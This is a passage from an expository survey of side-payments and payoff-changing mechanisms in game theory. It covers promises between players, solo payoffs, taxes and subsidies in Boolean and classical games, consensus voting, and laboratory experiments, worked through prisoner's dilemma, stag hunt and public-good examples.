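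However, paying whenever $p$ is false breaks the restriction on transfers at $\bar p\bar q\bar r$, where player 1's cost is only 1, so a payment above 1 would leave player 1 with a profit. With a payment of 3, player 1 would give up a goal for money, which the model is meant to rule out. At the hard equilibrium $p\bar q\bar r$, player 1 reaches the goal at a cost of 2, for a payoff of 1. By setting $p$ to false, player 1 would lose the goal but make a profit of 2, for a payoff of 2.

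There are two ways around this. Player 2 can promise to pay whenever $p$ is false and $r$ is true, as in the last column of the table. Player 2 controls neither variable, and any $x$ with $1 < x \le 3$ is then allowed. Alternatively, Harrenstein and colleagues suggest assuming a base level of unavoidable costs. Adding 2 to player 1's cost at every profile doesn't change player 1's choices, and it leaves enough cost to reimburse at $\bar p\bar q\bar r$.

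A payment tied to one exact profile is safe if the payer would lose a goal by avoiding it. In an example from *Endogenous games with goals*, players $a$ and $b$ each control a light switch. Player $a$ wants $b$'s light on, and $b$ wants both lights on. Turning $a$'s light on costs $a$ 5 and turning it off costs 4, while $b$'s switch costs $b$ 2 either way. Without a payment, $a$ turns its own light off. If $b$ contributes 3 to the cost of turning it on, $a$'s cost falls to 2, $b$'s total rises to 5, and both reach their goals. If the payment is due only when both lights are on, $b$ can avoid it by turning its own light off, but would then lose its goal.

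But $b$ would want to offer less, because any amount above 1 would persuade $a$. Unless money comes in indivisible units such as cents, $b$ has no best offer, since any offer above 1 can be lowered slightly and still work.

### The test with ordinary payoffs

If payoffs are ordinary numbers and utility is transferable, only the coalition's total payoff matters, as it does for a joint change. A payment for one member's move can leave every member better off exactly when the move raises that total. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000) expresses the same idea for two players. The payment has to be between what one player loses from the move and what the other gains, as with the factory and the fish farm.

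Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma passes this test. If the column player switches to cooperating, column loses 1 and row gains 2, so the total rises from 4 to 5. Row can promise column 1.5 for cooperating, which would give each of them 2.5 instead of 2. But row would still defect, so column has to make row the same promise. With both promises in place, the payoffs are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
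|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Each player now gets 0.5 more by cooperating, whatever the other does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium, and the two payments cancel out. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses a similar prisoner's dilemma, but there each player promises only the 1 that the other loses by cooperating. Both players are then indifferent between their actions, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium but mutual defection remains one too.

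Mutual promises may not cancel out if the players' incentives differ. In an example from *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026), player 1 gets 3 at the original equilibrium and would get 7 if both players cooperated without payments. Player 1 has to promise more than 4 to make the other player cooperate, while the other player has to promise only a little more than 2 to make player 1 cooperate. Player 1 ends up with less than 6, which is still better than the original equilibrium, but part of the gain from cooperating goes to the other player.

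The payer may also not know how much the other player needs to be paid. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026), players pay one another for keeping to an agreed action. A player will pay at most the largest loss that the other's deviation could cause, because the payer cannot tell which deviation would tempt the other player. In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating player loses 2 if the other defects, and the other gains 1 by defecting, so both would accept a payment between 1 and 2. Payments in these ranges would work, but Jackson and Wilkie prove that players who are free to promise anything may choose other payments.

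In the stag hunt, the outcome where both players hunt hare fails the test. If the column player alone switches to stag, column's payoff falls from 3 to 0 and row's stays at 3, so the total falls from 6 to 3. Column would need more than 3 in compensation, but row gains nothing from the switch, so no payment can leave both players better off after one of them moves. The total would rise to 8 if both switched, but blocking allows only one player to move.

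### Promises that the payer never has to keep

The row player can remove this equilibrium anyway, with a promise that is meant never to be paid. Suppose row promises to pay column 4 if column hunts stag and row hunts hare. The promise changes the payoffs in one cell:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | −1, 4 | 3, 3 |

Column now gets 4 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, whatever row does, so hunting stag is column's dominant action. Row can work this out, and gets 4 by hunting stag too but −1 by hunting hare. The only equilibrium is for both to hunt stag, and row pays nothing there.

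This is an off-path promise, meaning that the payment is tied to a profile the players do not end up playing. It does not satisfy the blocking conditions, because row's payoff would fall from 3 to −1 if only column moved. Row makes the promise because row will move too. Row avoids the payment by hunting stag, which is what both hunters want, whereas in the three-player Boolean game the payer spoiled the outcome by avoiding the payment.

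The promise has to depend on row's own action, because if row promised 4 whenever column hunted stag, row would owe the money even after a successful hunt and end up with 0. Goranko proves that promises tied only to the recipient's action cannot change the payoffs at just one profile, so they cannot reproduce row's promise exactly. But two such promises can have a similar effect. If each hunter promises the other 3.5 for hunting stag, stag becomes dominant for both, and the payments cancel when both hunt stag.

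Row's promise also makes hunting stag less risky for row compared with hunting hare. If column hunts stag with probability $p$, hunting hare now gives row $-p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 4p$ on average, while hunting stag still gives $4p$. Row should therefore hunt stag if $p$ is above 3/8, whereas without the promise $p$ had to be above 3/4. If row thinks column is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, row should now hunt stag.

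An outsider can make such promises too. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) describes two users who each choose between a fast and a slow service. A user gets 6 from the fast service and 4 from the slow one when using it alone, and half as much when sharing it. An outsider who wants them to choose different services promises user 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast one, and user 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service becomes dominant for user 1 and the slow one for user 2, so they choose different services and the outsider owes nothing.

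Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outsider can secure a profile at no cost exactly when it is already an equilibrium of the original game. An outsider can therefore secure hunting stag together for free, but would have to pay each player in the prisoner's dilemma the 1 they could gain by defecting to secure mutual cooperation. The two players can secure cooperation themselves without any net payment, because each of them both pays and receives.

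### What makes a promise effective

A promise can change behaviour only if the parties can tell when the payment is due. Jackson and Wilkie assume that everyone sees the promises and that a third party, such as a court, can observe the actions. The court needs to observe only the recipient's action if the promise depends on that alone, but for row's promise in the stag hunt it needs to know what both hunters did. Observing actions is not enough if players randomise because, as Monderer and Tennenholtz point out, an outsider can see which action a player took but not the probability with which the player chose it.

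The recipient also has to believe that the payer will pay. If row hunted hare while column waited for the stag, row would rather keep the 3 than pay column, so column has no reason to rely on the promise unless someone can enforce it. *Side-Payments and the Cost of Conflict* compares binding and non-binding offers in a game where two parties can settle before a costly conflict. In theory, if offers are binding, the proposer makes one that strongly favours the proposer, the responder accepts, and there is no conflict. If offers are not binding, proposers offer nothing and conflict always follows. In laboratory experiments, binding offers reduced conflict, but responders rejected 30 per cent of them and proposers offered more equal shares than the theory predicts. An enforceable offer can therefore fail even when the responder would gain by accepting it.

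Finally, the payer must have enough money to keep the promise, even if the payment never falls due. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, studies a budget constraint that limits a player's promise at each profile to their own payoff there. In the stag hunt, row has only 3 when row hunts hare and column hunts stag. A promise of 3 would leave column indifferent between hare and stag, so hunting hare together would still be an equilibrium. Row needs savings or outside funds to promise 4.

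Avramopoulos (2016), in *Jump-starting coordination in a stag hunt*, proposes that an outside insurer cover the losses of networks that are early to adopt upgrades to the Internet's basic protocols. A network that is alone in adopting a secure version of the routing protocol, for example, bears the cost but becomes no more secure until others adopt it too. The insurance would make it safer for each network to go first.

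The insurer's reserves have to grow with the number of players. Suppose a stag hunt needs all ten hunters, and an insurer promises that if the hunt fails, it will pay 3.5 to each player who hunted stag. Each hunter then gets at least 3.5 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so all ten hunt stag and the insurer pays nothing. But if one hunter hunts hare by mistake, the insurer owes the other nine a total of 31.5.

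## Predicting the payments players will offer one another

Side-payments can remove a bad equilibrium only if someone offers them. A player who can promise money may prefer to use promises to get a larger share of the gains. Jackson and Wilkie therefore treat the promises as moves in a game. They find that two players often will not offer the payments that would give them the highest total payoff, even if both know everything about the game, contracts cost nothing and a court enforces every promise.

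### A game in two stages

In the first stage, all players announce their promises at the same time. Player $i$ promises player $j$ an amount $\tau_{ij}(a) \ge 0$ for each profile $a$. The amount may depend on anyone's action, including $i$'s own. In the second stage, the players have seen all the promises and play the original game. If they choose $a$, player $i$ ends up with

$$U_i(a,\tau) = u_i(a) + \sum_{j \ne i}\bigl(\tau_{ji}(a) - \tau_{ij}(a)\bigr).$$

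Jackson and Wilkie look for subgame perfect equilibria of this larger game. In such an equilibrium, the players' second-stage actions form a Nash equilibrium after every possible set of promises, including unexpected ones, and no player can gain by announcing different promises. This rules out empty threats, in which a player threatens to respond to a promise with an action they would not want to take. But several Nash equilibria may follow the same promises, and the theory allows any of them, so a player who makes an unexpected promise may end up in the equilibrium that is worst for them.

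An outcome is supportable if the two-stage game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players announce their promises without randomising and then play that outcome. A Nash equilibrium of the original game survives if it is supportable with its original payoffs.

### Why the players do not offer the efficient payments

In Jackson and Wilkie's main example, two players each decide whether to contribute one unit of a public good. A contribution costs 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth 3. A player who contributes alone gets 4 − 5 = −1, and if both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2.

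| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't** | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. If both players contribute, either could gain 2 by stopping, which would cost the other 3. Each player could therefore afford to pay the other 2 for contributing. With both promises in place, the payoffs are:

| | Contribute | Don't |
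|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Don't** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both players contributing is now an equilibrium, and neither player can do better by not contributing, whatever the other does. But if column promises 2, row has a better promise to make. Row can offer column slightly more than 1, say $1 + \varepsilon$, for every contribution that either player makes. Column's promise of 2 still stands, so the payoffs become:

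| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | $2 - 2\varepsilon,\ 2 + 2\varepsilon$ | $-\varepsilon,\ 3 + \varepsilon$ |
| **Don't** | $3 - \varepsilon,\ \varepsilon$ | $0,\ 0$ |

Row now does better by not contributing, whatever column does. Column knows this and contributes alone, since that gives it $\varepsilon$ instead of nothing. Row gets almost 3 instead of 2, and the total payoff falls from 4 to 3.

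Row's promise to pay column when row itself contributes is essential because it removes the equilibrium in which row contributes alone and gets only 1. If row offered $1 + \varepsilon$ only for column's contribution, that equilibrium would remain, alongside the one in which column contributes alone.

### What a player can secure alone

The solo payoff is the most a player can secure when only that player may make promises, counting the worst equilibrium that follows. Formally,

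$$s_i = \sup_{\tau_i} \ \min_{\mu \in \text{NE}(\tau_i)} U_i(\mu, \tau_i),$$

where $\text{NE}(\tau_i)$ is the set of Nash equilibria, including mixed ones, after $i$'s promises. The supremum, sup, is needed because there may be no best promise, only better and better ones.

In the public-good game, row can promise column $1 + \varepsilon$ for contributing. In the only equilibrium that follows, column contributes alone and row gets $3 - \varepsilon$. Row's solo payoff is therefore 3, and so is column's. No outcome can give both players 3, because the highest total is 4.

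Jackson and Wilkie prove (Theorem 2) that an outcome of a two-player game is supportable only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. Row can cancel any promises column makes by promising the same amounts back, then add the promises that would have been best if only row could make promises. Row can therefore always secure the solo payoff. In the public-good game, the only equilibria of the two-stage game are inefficient, and the players randomise over the promises they make.

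Theorem 3 gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the players to be able to support an outcome. They may need promises that keep them from leaving it, and typically a player promises to hand over whatever they would gain by leaving. But the other player would receive that money, and so might pay the first player to leave. Each player's payoff must therefore be at least their modified solo payoff, which is the most the player can secure when the other's minimal promises of this kind are already in place.

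For a symmetric prisoner's dilemma, the condition compares the temptation, which is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, with the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. A player who defects and pays the other to keep cooperating gains the temptation but has to cover the other's loss. Mutual cooperation is therefore supportable exactly when the temptation is no larger than the loss. In the public-good game, the temptation is 2 and the loss is 1, so cooperation fails. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, both numbers are 1. Mutual cooperation is supportable there if both players promise that whoever defects alone will pay the other 1. The two games have the same dominant actions and equilibrium, so whether side-payments work depends only on the sizes of the payoffs.

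### Equilibria that survive and equilibria that do not

By Theorem 1, a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game survives exactly when it gives both players at least their solo payoffs. If it does, the players can make no promises and play it. A player who does make a promise can expect the resulting equilibrium that is worst for them, which gives them no more than their solo payoff.

The condition can remove a bad equilibrium. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Row can secure the better equilibrium by promising to pay column 2 if row chooses B and column chooses A, a payment that is never made in equilibrium. Each player's solo payoff is therefore 2, so only the equilibrium in which both choose A survives. The condition also removes the bad equilibrium in the two-player stag hunt, where each hunter's solo payoff is 4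 but each gets only 3 if both hunt hare.

But the condition can also remove a good equilibrium, as in another of Jackson and Wilkie's examples:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |

Without payments, up and left is an equilibrium with the highest total. With payments, row can promise to pay column a large sum if row chooses anything but middle, and a tiny sum if column chooses centre. Row is then certain to choose middle, column chooses centre, and row gets almost 3. Column can do the same with down and right. Both solo payoffs are 3, more than the 2 each player gets from up and left, so the efficient equilibrium does not survive, and neither does any other. The availability of contracts may therefore leave the players worse off.

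Side-payments lead to efficient outcomes more reliably when only one side causes harm. Jackson and Wilkie show that a polluter and its victim can support the efficient outcome, as Coase argued, if the victim's actions do not affect the polluter. The victim pays the polluter to change its behaviour, and the polluter has no reason to pay the victim for anything. In the public-good game, each player's actions affect the other, so each can try to make the other the only contributor.

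Side-payments may or may not let two competing firms support their most profitable arrangement, depending on whether they choose quantities or prices. Suppose the firms have no costs, each chooses a quantity to produce, and the market price is 10 minus the total quantity. Together they can earn at most 25. One firm can commit to producing 6 units and pay its rival 4, the most the rival could then earn by competing, to produce nothing. The first firm earns 24 and keeps 20. The rival could do the same, and 25 is not enough to give both firms 20, so they cannot support the most profitable arrangement. If the firms choose prices instead, and the firm with the lower price takes the whole market, they can support the monopoly price by each promising to give its rival half the monopoly profit if it undercuts. Efficiency here concerns only the players, and customers are better off when the firms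 fail to reach it.

### Adding a third player

The results are different with three or more players. Jackson and Wilkie prove that, in this case, every pure Nash equilibrium survives and an outcome is supportable if it gives every player at least as much as some pure Nash equilibrium does.

The reason is that, with more than two players, one player can no longer cancel another's promises at no net cost. Suppose player A promises to pay every other player 100 if A takes a certain action. If B is the only other player, B can cancel this commitment by promising to pay A 100 for taking the action. With two other players, A would owe 200, so B would have to promise A 200 to cancel the commitment and would receive only 100 of it.

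In the public-good game, adding a bystander with no actions and no stake is enough to get both players to contribute. Row and column can each promise to pay 12 to the other and 12 to the bystander if only one of them contributes. If they both make these promises, both contribute and nobody pays. If row makes different promises, column expects nobody to contribute and has a reason not to contribute alone. Row could try to pay column to do so, but column would then owe 12 to row and 12 to the bystander. Row would have to cover all 24 and would get only 12 back, and the 12 that goes to the bystander is far more than a free ride is worth.

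The same kind of commitment can also sustain bad equilibria. Three hunters can each commit to hunting hare by promising to pay the other two a large sum if they hunt stag instead. No single hunter can then gain by changing their own promise, because the other two are still committed to hare. Side-payments therefore eliminate this equilibrium with two hunters, but not necessarily with three. With more players, the theory's prediction is less precise, because it allows both the best outcome and the equilibrium the players wanted to leave.

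It also considers only one player changing promises at a time. If all the players but one could act together, they could cancel the remaining player's promises, as a single opponent can in a two-player game. Jackson and Wilkie point out that outcomes would then often be inefficient again.

### Players who put goals before money

Turrini's *Endogenous Boolean Games* applied this kind of negotiation to Boolean games, where players care first about achieving their goals and only then about costs. His later work *Endogenous games with goals* allows more general games and gives an example in which two robots, Ann and Bob, can lift and move a heavy block only together. Ann's goal is to have the block lifted and moved, while Bob's is only to try to lift it. Trying to lift the block uses 5 units of Ann's energy and 10 of Bob's, and trying to move it uses another 3 of Ann's and another 10 of Bob's.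 Without payments, Bob tries to lift the block but will not try to move it, so Ann cannot reach her goal and does nothing.

Ann can solve this by offering Bob 10 units for trying to move the block. Bob is then indifferent, and the outcome in which both robots lift and move it is supportable. Ann bears a cost of 18 and reaches her goal, while Bob still bears a cost of 10. As with the light switches, Ann could slightly lower any offer above 10, so only an offer of exactly 10 is stable, with Bob resolving his indifference in her favour.

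For two players, the solo-payoff test works as it does with ordinary payoffs. For three, the result that every equilibrium survives no longer holds. Suppose all outcomes cost the players the same, one player has a goal that requires a particular choice from everyone, and the other two have no goals. Many profiles are equilibria because nobody can reach the goal by moving alone. With ordinary payoffs, commitments could protect these equilibria, since cancelling them would cost more than the goal was worth. But a player who puts the goal first will pay any amount to reach it. If that player's resources exceed whatever the others can promise, the player will break the commitments, and equilibria that miss the goal will not survive.

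This result also depends on how the model values goals. A player can inflate the original Boolean bonus by promising a large sum at an irrelevant outcome. *Endogenous games with goals* gives a three-player example in which everyone has a dominant action that reaches their own goal, yet the resulting equilibrium does not survive because someone always wants to make such a promise. The example is better read as a reason to change the payoff formula than as a prediction about real negotiations.

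### Rules under which players offer better payments

Other models reach more favourable results for two players by changing what they may promise or when a promise takes effect.

Before Jackson and Wilkie, economists including Guttman in 1978 and Varian in 1994 had proposed mutual payments for public goods. In Varian's compensation mechanism, as applied to the prisoner's dilemma, each player names an amount to pay the other for cooperating, and both then decide whether to cooperate. The amount can depend only on the other player's action, so in the public-good game row cannot charge itself for contributing. If row offers less than 2, there is an equilibrium in which row contributes alone and gets 1, and the risk of that outcome can keep row's offer at 2. Efficiency therefore depends on a restriction that the players would want to break. Jackson and Wilkie note that many real donors do break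 it by offering to match any contributions, including their own.

Yamada shows that the right to refuse payments is not enough to protect players from manipulation. In the same public-good game, row can refuse all of column's payments and promise column 1.5 for contributing alone. The refusal leaves row with no reason to contribute, just as row's charge on itself did. Column then contributes for a gain of 0.5, and row gets 2.5.

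Yamada restores efficiency by making the contracts depend on one another. Each player accepts payments only if the others have made exactly the expected offers, and all the payments lapse if anyone rejects one. If a player makes a different offer, the whole agreement fails and play returns to an equilibrium of the original game. This works for any number of players. Jackson and Wilkie suggest a similar solution, a contract that forbids further contracts between the parties. The parties could also agree to divide the total payoff equally at every outcome. In the public-good game, contributing would then be dominant for both players, and neither could gain from another promise. But a full account would have to explain why self-interested players would sign such a contract.

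Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, model the negotiation of contracts and find almost the opposite of Jackson and Wilkie's pattern. With two players, all the equilibria they consider are efficient. With more than two, all of them can be inefficient if players are free to stay out of the negotiations, because some prefer to benefit from the others' agreement without joining it.

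Suppose three players can each contribute at a cost of 5, and every contribution gives each player 3. A player would not contribute alone, but two players who sign an agreement will both contribute, since each contribution gives the pair 6. If all three sign, each gets 9 − 5 = 4. If one stays out, the other two get 6 − 5 = 1 each and the outsider gets 6. A player therefore does better by staying out when the other two sign, which lowers the total payoff from 12 to 8. In Jackson and Wilkie's model, players cannot opt out of the negotiations, and a joint outcome is easier to support when there are three of them.

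The order of offers may matter less. Jackson and Wilkie argue that taking turns would not change their main conclusion as long as each player can respond to the other's promises, since each could still secure the solo payoff. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that alternating offers do allow more efficiency than simultaneous ones, in the sense that more efficient outcomes that are already equilibria remain so when players can contract. In the public-good game, the efficient outcome is not an equilibrium to begin with.

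### Allowing only payments that the players actually make

Many of the promises described so far work because nobody ever has to pay them. In *Contingent Transfers as an Incentive for Cooperation in Noncooperative Games*, Dubey and Sahi (2024) consider this too permissive. If players can agree on payments at outcomes that never occur, they can make any pure outcome an equilibrium by requiring any player who unilaterally deviates from it to pay a large sum. Dubey and Sahi therefore require transparency, meaning that payments may be due only at outcomes that occur with positive probability in equilibrium. They also require budget balance, so the players need no net money from outside, and that each player do at least as well as in the original equilibrium.

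These conditions rule out both players cooperating with certainty in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public-good game, they would allow payments only between two players who both contribute. Each would need at least 4 to keep contributing, but they have only 4 between them.

Partial cooperation is still possible. Applying Dubey and Sahi's formula to the public-good game, row should pay column 2 when column contributes alone:

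| | Contribute | Don't |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| **Don't** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If column contributes, row gets 2 whether or not it contributes, so it can randomise. If row contributes with probability $p$, column expects $1 + p$ from contributing and $4p$ from not contributing, so column contributes as long as $p$ is at most 1/3. At 1/3, row gets 2 and column gets 4/3 on average, for a total of 10/3. This is much better than nothing, though less than the 4 they would get if both always contributed. It is the best the players can do if the payment in this cell is the only one available.

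Transparent payments can also let both players benefit from a worse threat, in the form of a lower payoff from mutual defection. For example, in a game scaled so that a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0, mutual cooperation might give each player almost 1 and mutual defection slightly more than 1/2. No payment of this kind helps in that game. But if the payoff from mutual defection drops close enough to zero, payments can give the players almost 0.75 each on average, provided that chance decides who plays which role.

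In other games, a transparent payment can be enough to produce a better outcome. Dubey and Sahi describe a strong worker, Rowena, and a weaker one, Colin, whose employer gives half of their total output to whoever produces more. Colin cannot win if both work hard, so he sometimes slacks off, and so does Rowena. On average she gets about 35 and he gets nothing. If Rowena promises Colin 32 out of her bonus when both work hard, working hard becomes dominant for him, and her best response is to work hard too. She actually makes the payment, and both gain, since she now gets 39 and he gets 2.

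Dubey and Sahi assume that the players go to court together to register a payment that benefits them all, but do not model how the players choose it. Their results therefore describe what willing players could agree on. The solo-payoff test instead concerns what players can extract from one another.

### Payments before a vote

Payments are more effective when the players vote on a common decision. Kavner (2026), in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers*, studies a consensus rule, under which a proposal passes only if everyone ranks it first. Otherwise a default applies. Before voting, the players can promise one another payments that depend on which alternative wins. In his example, five voters compare a proposal with the default:

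| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Proposal | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| Proposal with payments | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 17 |

Voter 5 pays the others a total of 4 if the proposal wins, which leaves each of them exactly as well off as under the default, so everyone can vote for the proposal. Kavner proves that under consensus there is always a strong Nash equilibrium (one from which no coalition can profitably depart) that makes every participant at least as well off as before. In every such equilibrium, the winning alternative has the highest total payoff.

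The result depends largely on the consensus rule. Under consensus, a voter who withholds support from the proposal gets the default, like everyone else, whereas a player in the public-good game can withhold a contribution and still benefit from the other's. The proof also assumes that voters outside a departing coalition vote truthfully given their new payoffs. If they keep their old votes, there may be no equilibrium. For other voting rules, Kavner proves that any stable outcome must have the highest total, but not that one exists.

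In *Unlocking Democratic Efficiency*, Lazrak and Zhang (2025) obtain a similar result for majority and other quota rules. They assume instead that a group that wants to change the arrangement may add promises freely but may withdraw a promise only if the recipient agrees. Strong equilibria then exist, and a reform with a positive total benefit passes. Without this assumption, even an ordinary Nash equilibrium may not exist.

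Such promises can matter even if the reform would pass without any payments. Suppose three members vote by majority on a reform worth 5, 1 and −3 to them. The first two support it, but the third could pay the second a little more than 1 to vote against it. If the first promises to pay the second 2 if the reform passes, the second would lose 3 if it failed. The third would gain only 3 from its failure, so the third can no longer make an offer that benefits them both.

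### What people do in experiments

Laboratory tests have focused on the compensation mechanism, in which a player can pay only for the other's cooperation. Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, found encouraging support for it, as well as signs that participants' preferences for cooperation and fairness affected how they responded to the payments.

Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, tested the mechanism in prisoner's dilemmas whose two players had different payoffs. The players simultaneously chose binding, non-negative payments for each other's cooperation, learned the amounts, and then played the game. In these games, any pair of payments that can lead to mutual cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium also leaves mutual defection as an equilibrium. Such payments turn the prisoner's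 dilemma into a coordination game, so players who choose the right amounts still have to trust each other.

A symmetric example shows where this second equilibrium comes from. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 4, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 5 while the lone cooperator gets 0. If each player offers 1.5 for the other's cooperation, the payoffs are:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
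|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 1.5, 3.5 |
| **Defect** | 3.5, 1.5 | 2, 2 |

A player should now cooperate only if the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. Payments above 2 would make cooperation dominant, but no subgame perfect equilibrium includes them, because each player could save money by offering slightly less.

In the experiment, players cooperated much less often when they could not make payments. Mutual cooperation was most likely when both payments were large enough and equal, although the theory gives equal payments no special role. Payments also increased cooperation when the experimenters imposed them.

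Bracht later tested the mechanism in a simpler game, because in earlier experiments a player's best choice had depended on what they believed the other would do. The results were again encouraging, but motives other than individual gain still interfered with the incentives the payments created. None of these experiments gave players the full freedom of Jackson and Wilkie's model. Participants who could only offer to pay the other player for cooperating could not promise to pay the other player if they themselves cooperated, which is the promise that undermines the efficient outcome in the public-good game.

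## Taxes, subsidies and penalties set from outside

Unlike players who offer side-payments, a government or network operator can change the payoffs even if no player would pay for the change, and it need not compete for a share of the gains. But it needs the authority to charge players or the budget to pay them, and it must know enough about their payoffs to set the right amounts.

### One good equilibrium, or only good ones

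Wooldridge and colleagues distinguish two versions of a designer's aim that the outcome have some property, such as a clean river. Under weak implementation, at least one equilibrium of the changed game has the property. Under strong implementation, the changed game has at least one equilibrium and every equilibrium has the property. In the stag hunt, a designer who wants both hunters to hunt stag already has weak implementation. For strong implementation, the designer has to remove the equilibrium in which both hunt hare.

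Economists study the strong version in implementation theory, which Eric Maskin did much to develop. The designer does not know the players' preferences, but has a rule that lists the desirable outcomes for each possible set of preferences. The designer has to invent a single game whose equilibrium outcomes match the rule whatever the preferences are. *Making a Nash Equilibrium Resilient to Coalitions* (Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) recounts Maskin's proof that such a game exists if the rule satisfies two conditions, monotonicity and no veto power. The result needs at least three players.

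Monotonicity requires the rule to keep selecting an outcome when preferences change, unless some player now prefers an alternative to it that they did not prefer before. No game can implement a rule that violates this condition, because the players would have no new reason to deviate, and the old equilibrium would still produce an outcome that the rule no longer selects. No veto power requires the rule to select any outcome that all players but one rank first.

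Most of the designers below start with an existing game, know its payoffs and try to change them, whereas Maskin's designer invents the game and takes preferences as given.

### Taxes on players who put their goals first

Wooldridge and colleagues show that a designer can weakly implement a property in a Boolean game exactly when some initial equilibrium (an equilibrium of the game with all costs set to zero) has that property. The designer picks such an equilibrium and taxes every variable setting that differs from it. No tax needs to be more than slightly above the highest cost of any player's action.

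Strong implementation is harder, as the three-player game from the earlier sections shows. Whatever the costs, only three of its eight profiles can be equilibria. The table compares two charges that each remove $pqr$, the equilibrium in which player 2 misses their goal.

| Profile | Players who reach their goal | No tax | Player 1 pays 1.5 if $p$ is true | Player 2 pays 1.5 if $q$ is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
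| $pqr$ | 1, 3 | Equilibrium | – | – |
| $\bar p qr$ | 1, 2, 3 | – | Equilibrium | – |
| $p\bar q\bar r$ | 1, 2, 3 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |

Both charges achieve strong implementation if the designer wants everyone to reach their goal, but the charge on player 1 achieves only weak implementation if the designer wants $r$ to be true. No tax could do better, because $p\bar q\bar r$ is one of the hard equilibria that Harrenstein and colleagues identified.

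Wooldridge and colleagues suggest choosing between tax schemes by the worst equilibrium each one leaves, for instance by how much tax the players pay there. The charge on player 1 collects 1.5 at $p\bar q\bar r$. The charge on player 2 collects nothing, because $q$ is false in the only equilibrium left.

They also give a test for strong implementation with the simplest schemes, which charge 1 for one value of each variable and nothing for the other. The untaxed values form a target profile. Leaving other costs aside, players move closer to the target whenever they can without losing their goal. The scheme works if at least one player can make such a move from each bad initial equilibrium, and no player can from at least one good initial equilibrium. The target only has to attract players away from the bad equilibria, so it need not be an equilibrium itself.

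Taxes can also create an equilibrium in a game that has none without randomising. In one example, player 1's goal is always met, and player 1 sets $p$ to true because that is cheaper. As long as $p$ is true, player 2 wants $q$ and $r$ to match and player 3 wants them to differ, so one of them always wants to change. When $p$ is false, player 2 can also reach their goal by setting $q$ to true, and player 3 by setting $r$ to true. A tax of 10 on setting $p$ to true makes player 1 switch, and there is then an equilibrium with $q$ and $r$ both true. (The published example names the profile in which all three variables are false, but there player 3 would gain by changing $r$.)

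### Subsidies, and why charges are cheaper

The outsider in Monderer and Tennenholtz's model can promise payments but cannot charge anyone. They assume only that players avoid dominated actions, so the promises have to make the desired action dominant for each player. The least the outsider must pay to secure a profile $z$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_{i} \max_{x_i}\bigl(u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z)\bigr).$$

Each term is the most that player $i$ could gain by deviating from $z$ while the others keep to it. If $z$ is an equilibrium, all the terms are zero, so an outsider can secure it without paying anything.

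Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so it has a price. Suppose the outsider promises each cooperating player 1 if the other cooperates too, and 1.5 if the other defects:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 2.5, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating is now never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player defects. The outsider pays 2 in total, and the players' joint payoff before subsidies rises from 4 to 6. In the public-good game from the previous section, each player could gain 2 by not contributing, so the subsidy costs 4, which is the entire gain from cooperation.

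A designer with the authority to charge players can get the same result for nothing. A charge of 1.5 for defecting gives:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Cooperating is dominant, so nobody pays the charge for defecting, which is due only if it fails to deter someone. A subsidy for cooperating has to be paid every time it works.

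The designer could also make each defector pay the 1.5 to the other player, which would give the same payoffs as the earlier mutual promises. In *Attaining Equilibria Using Control Sets*, Polevoy and Schweichhart (2023) mention a general result of this kind by Polevoy and Dziubiński, who made any desired profile strictly dominant with taxes and subsidies that always cancel out.

Calculating the price of implementing a single profile is easy. But if the designer would accept any of several profiles, there are many combinations of actions to discourage, and Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-hard.

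### Paying for a gradual transition

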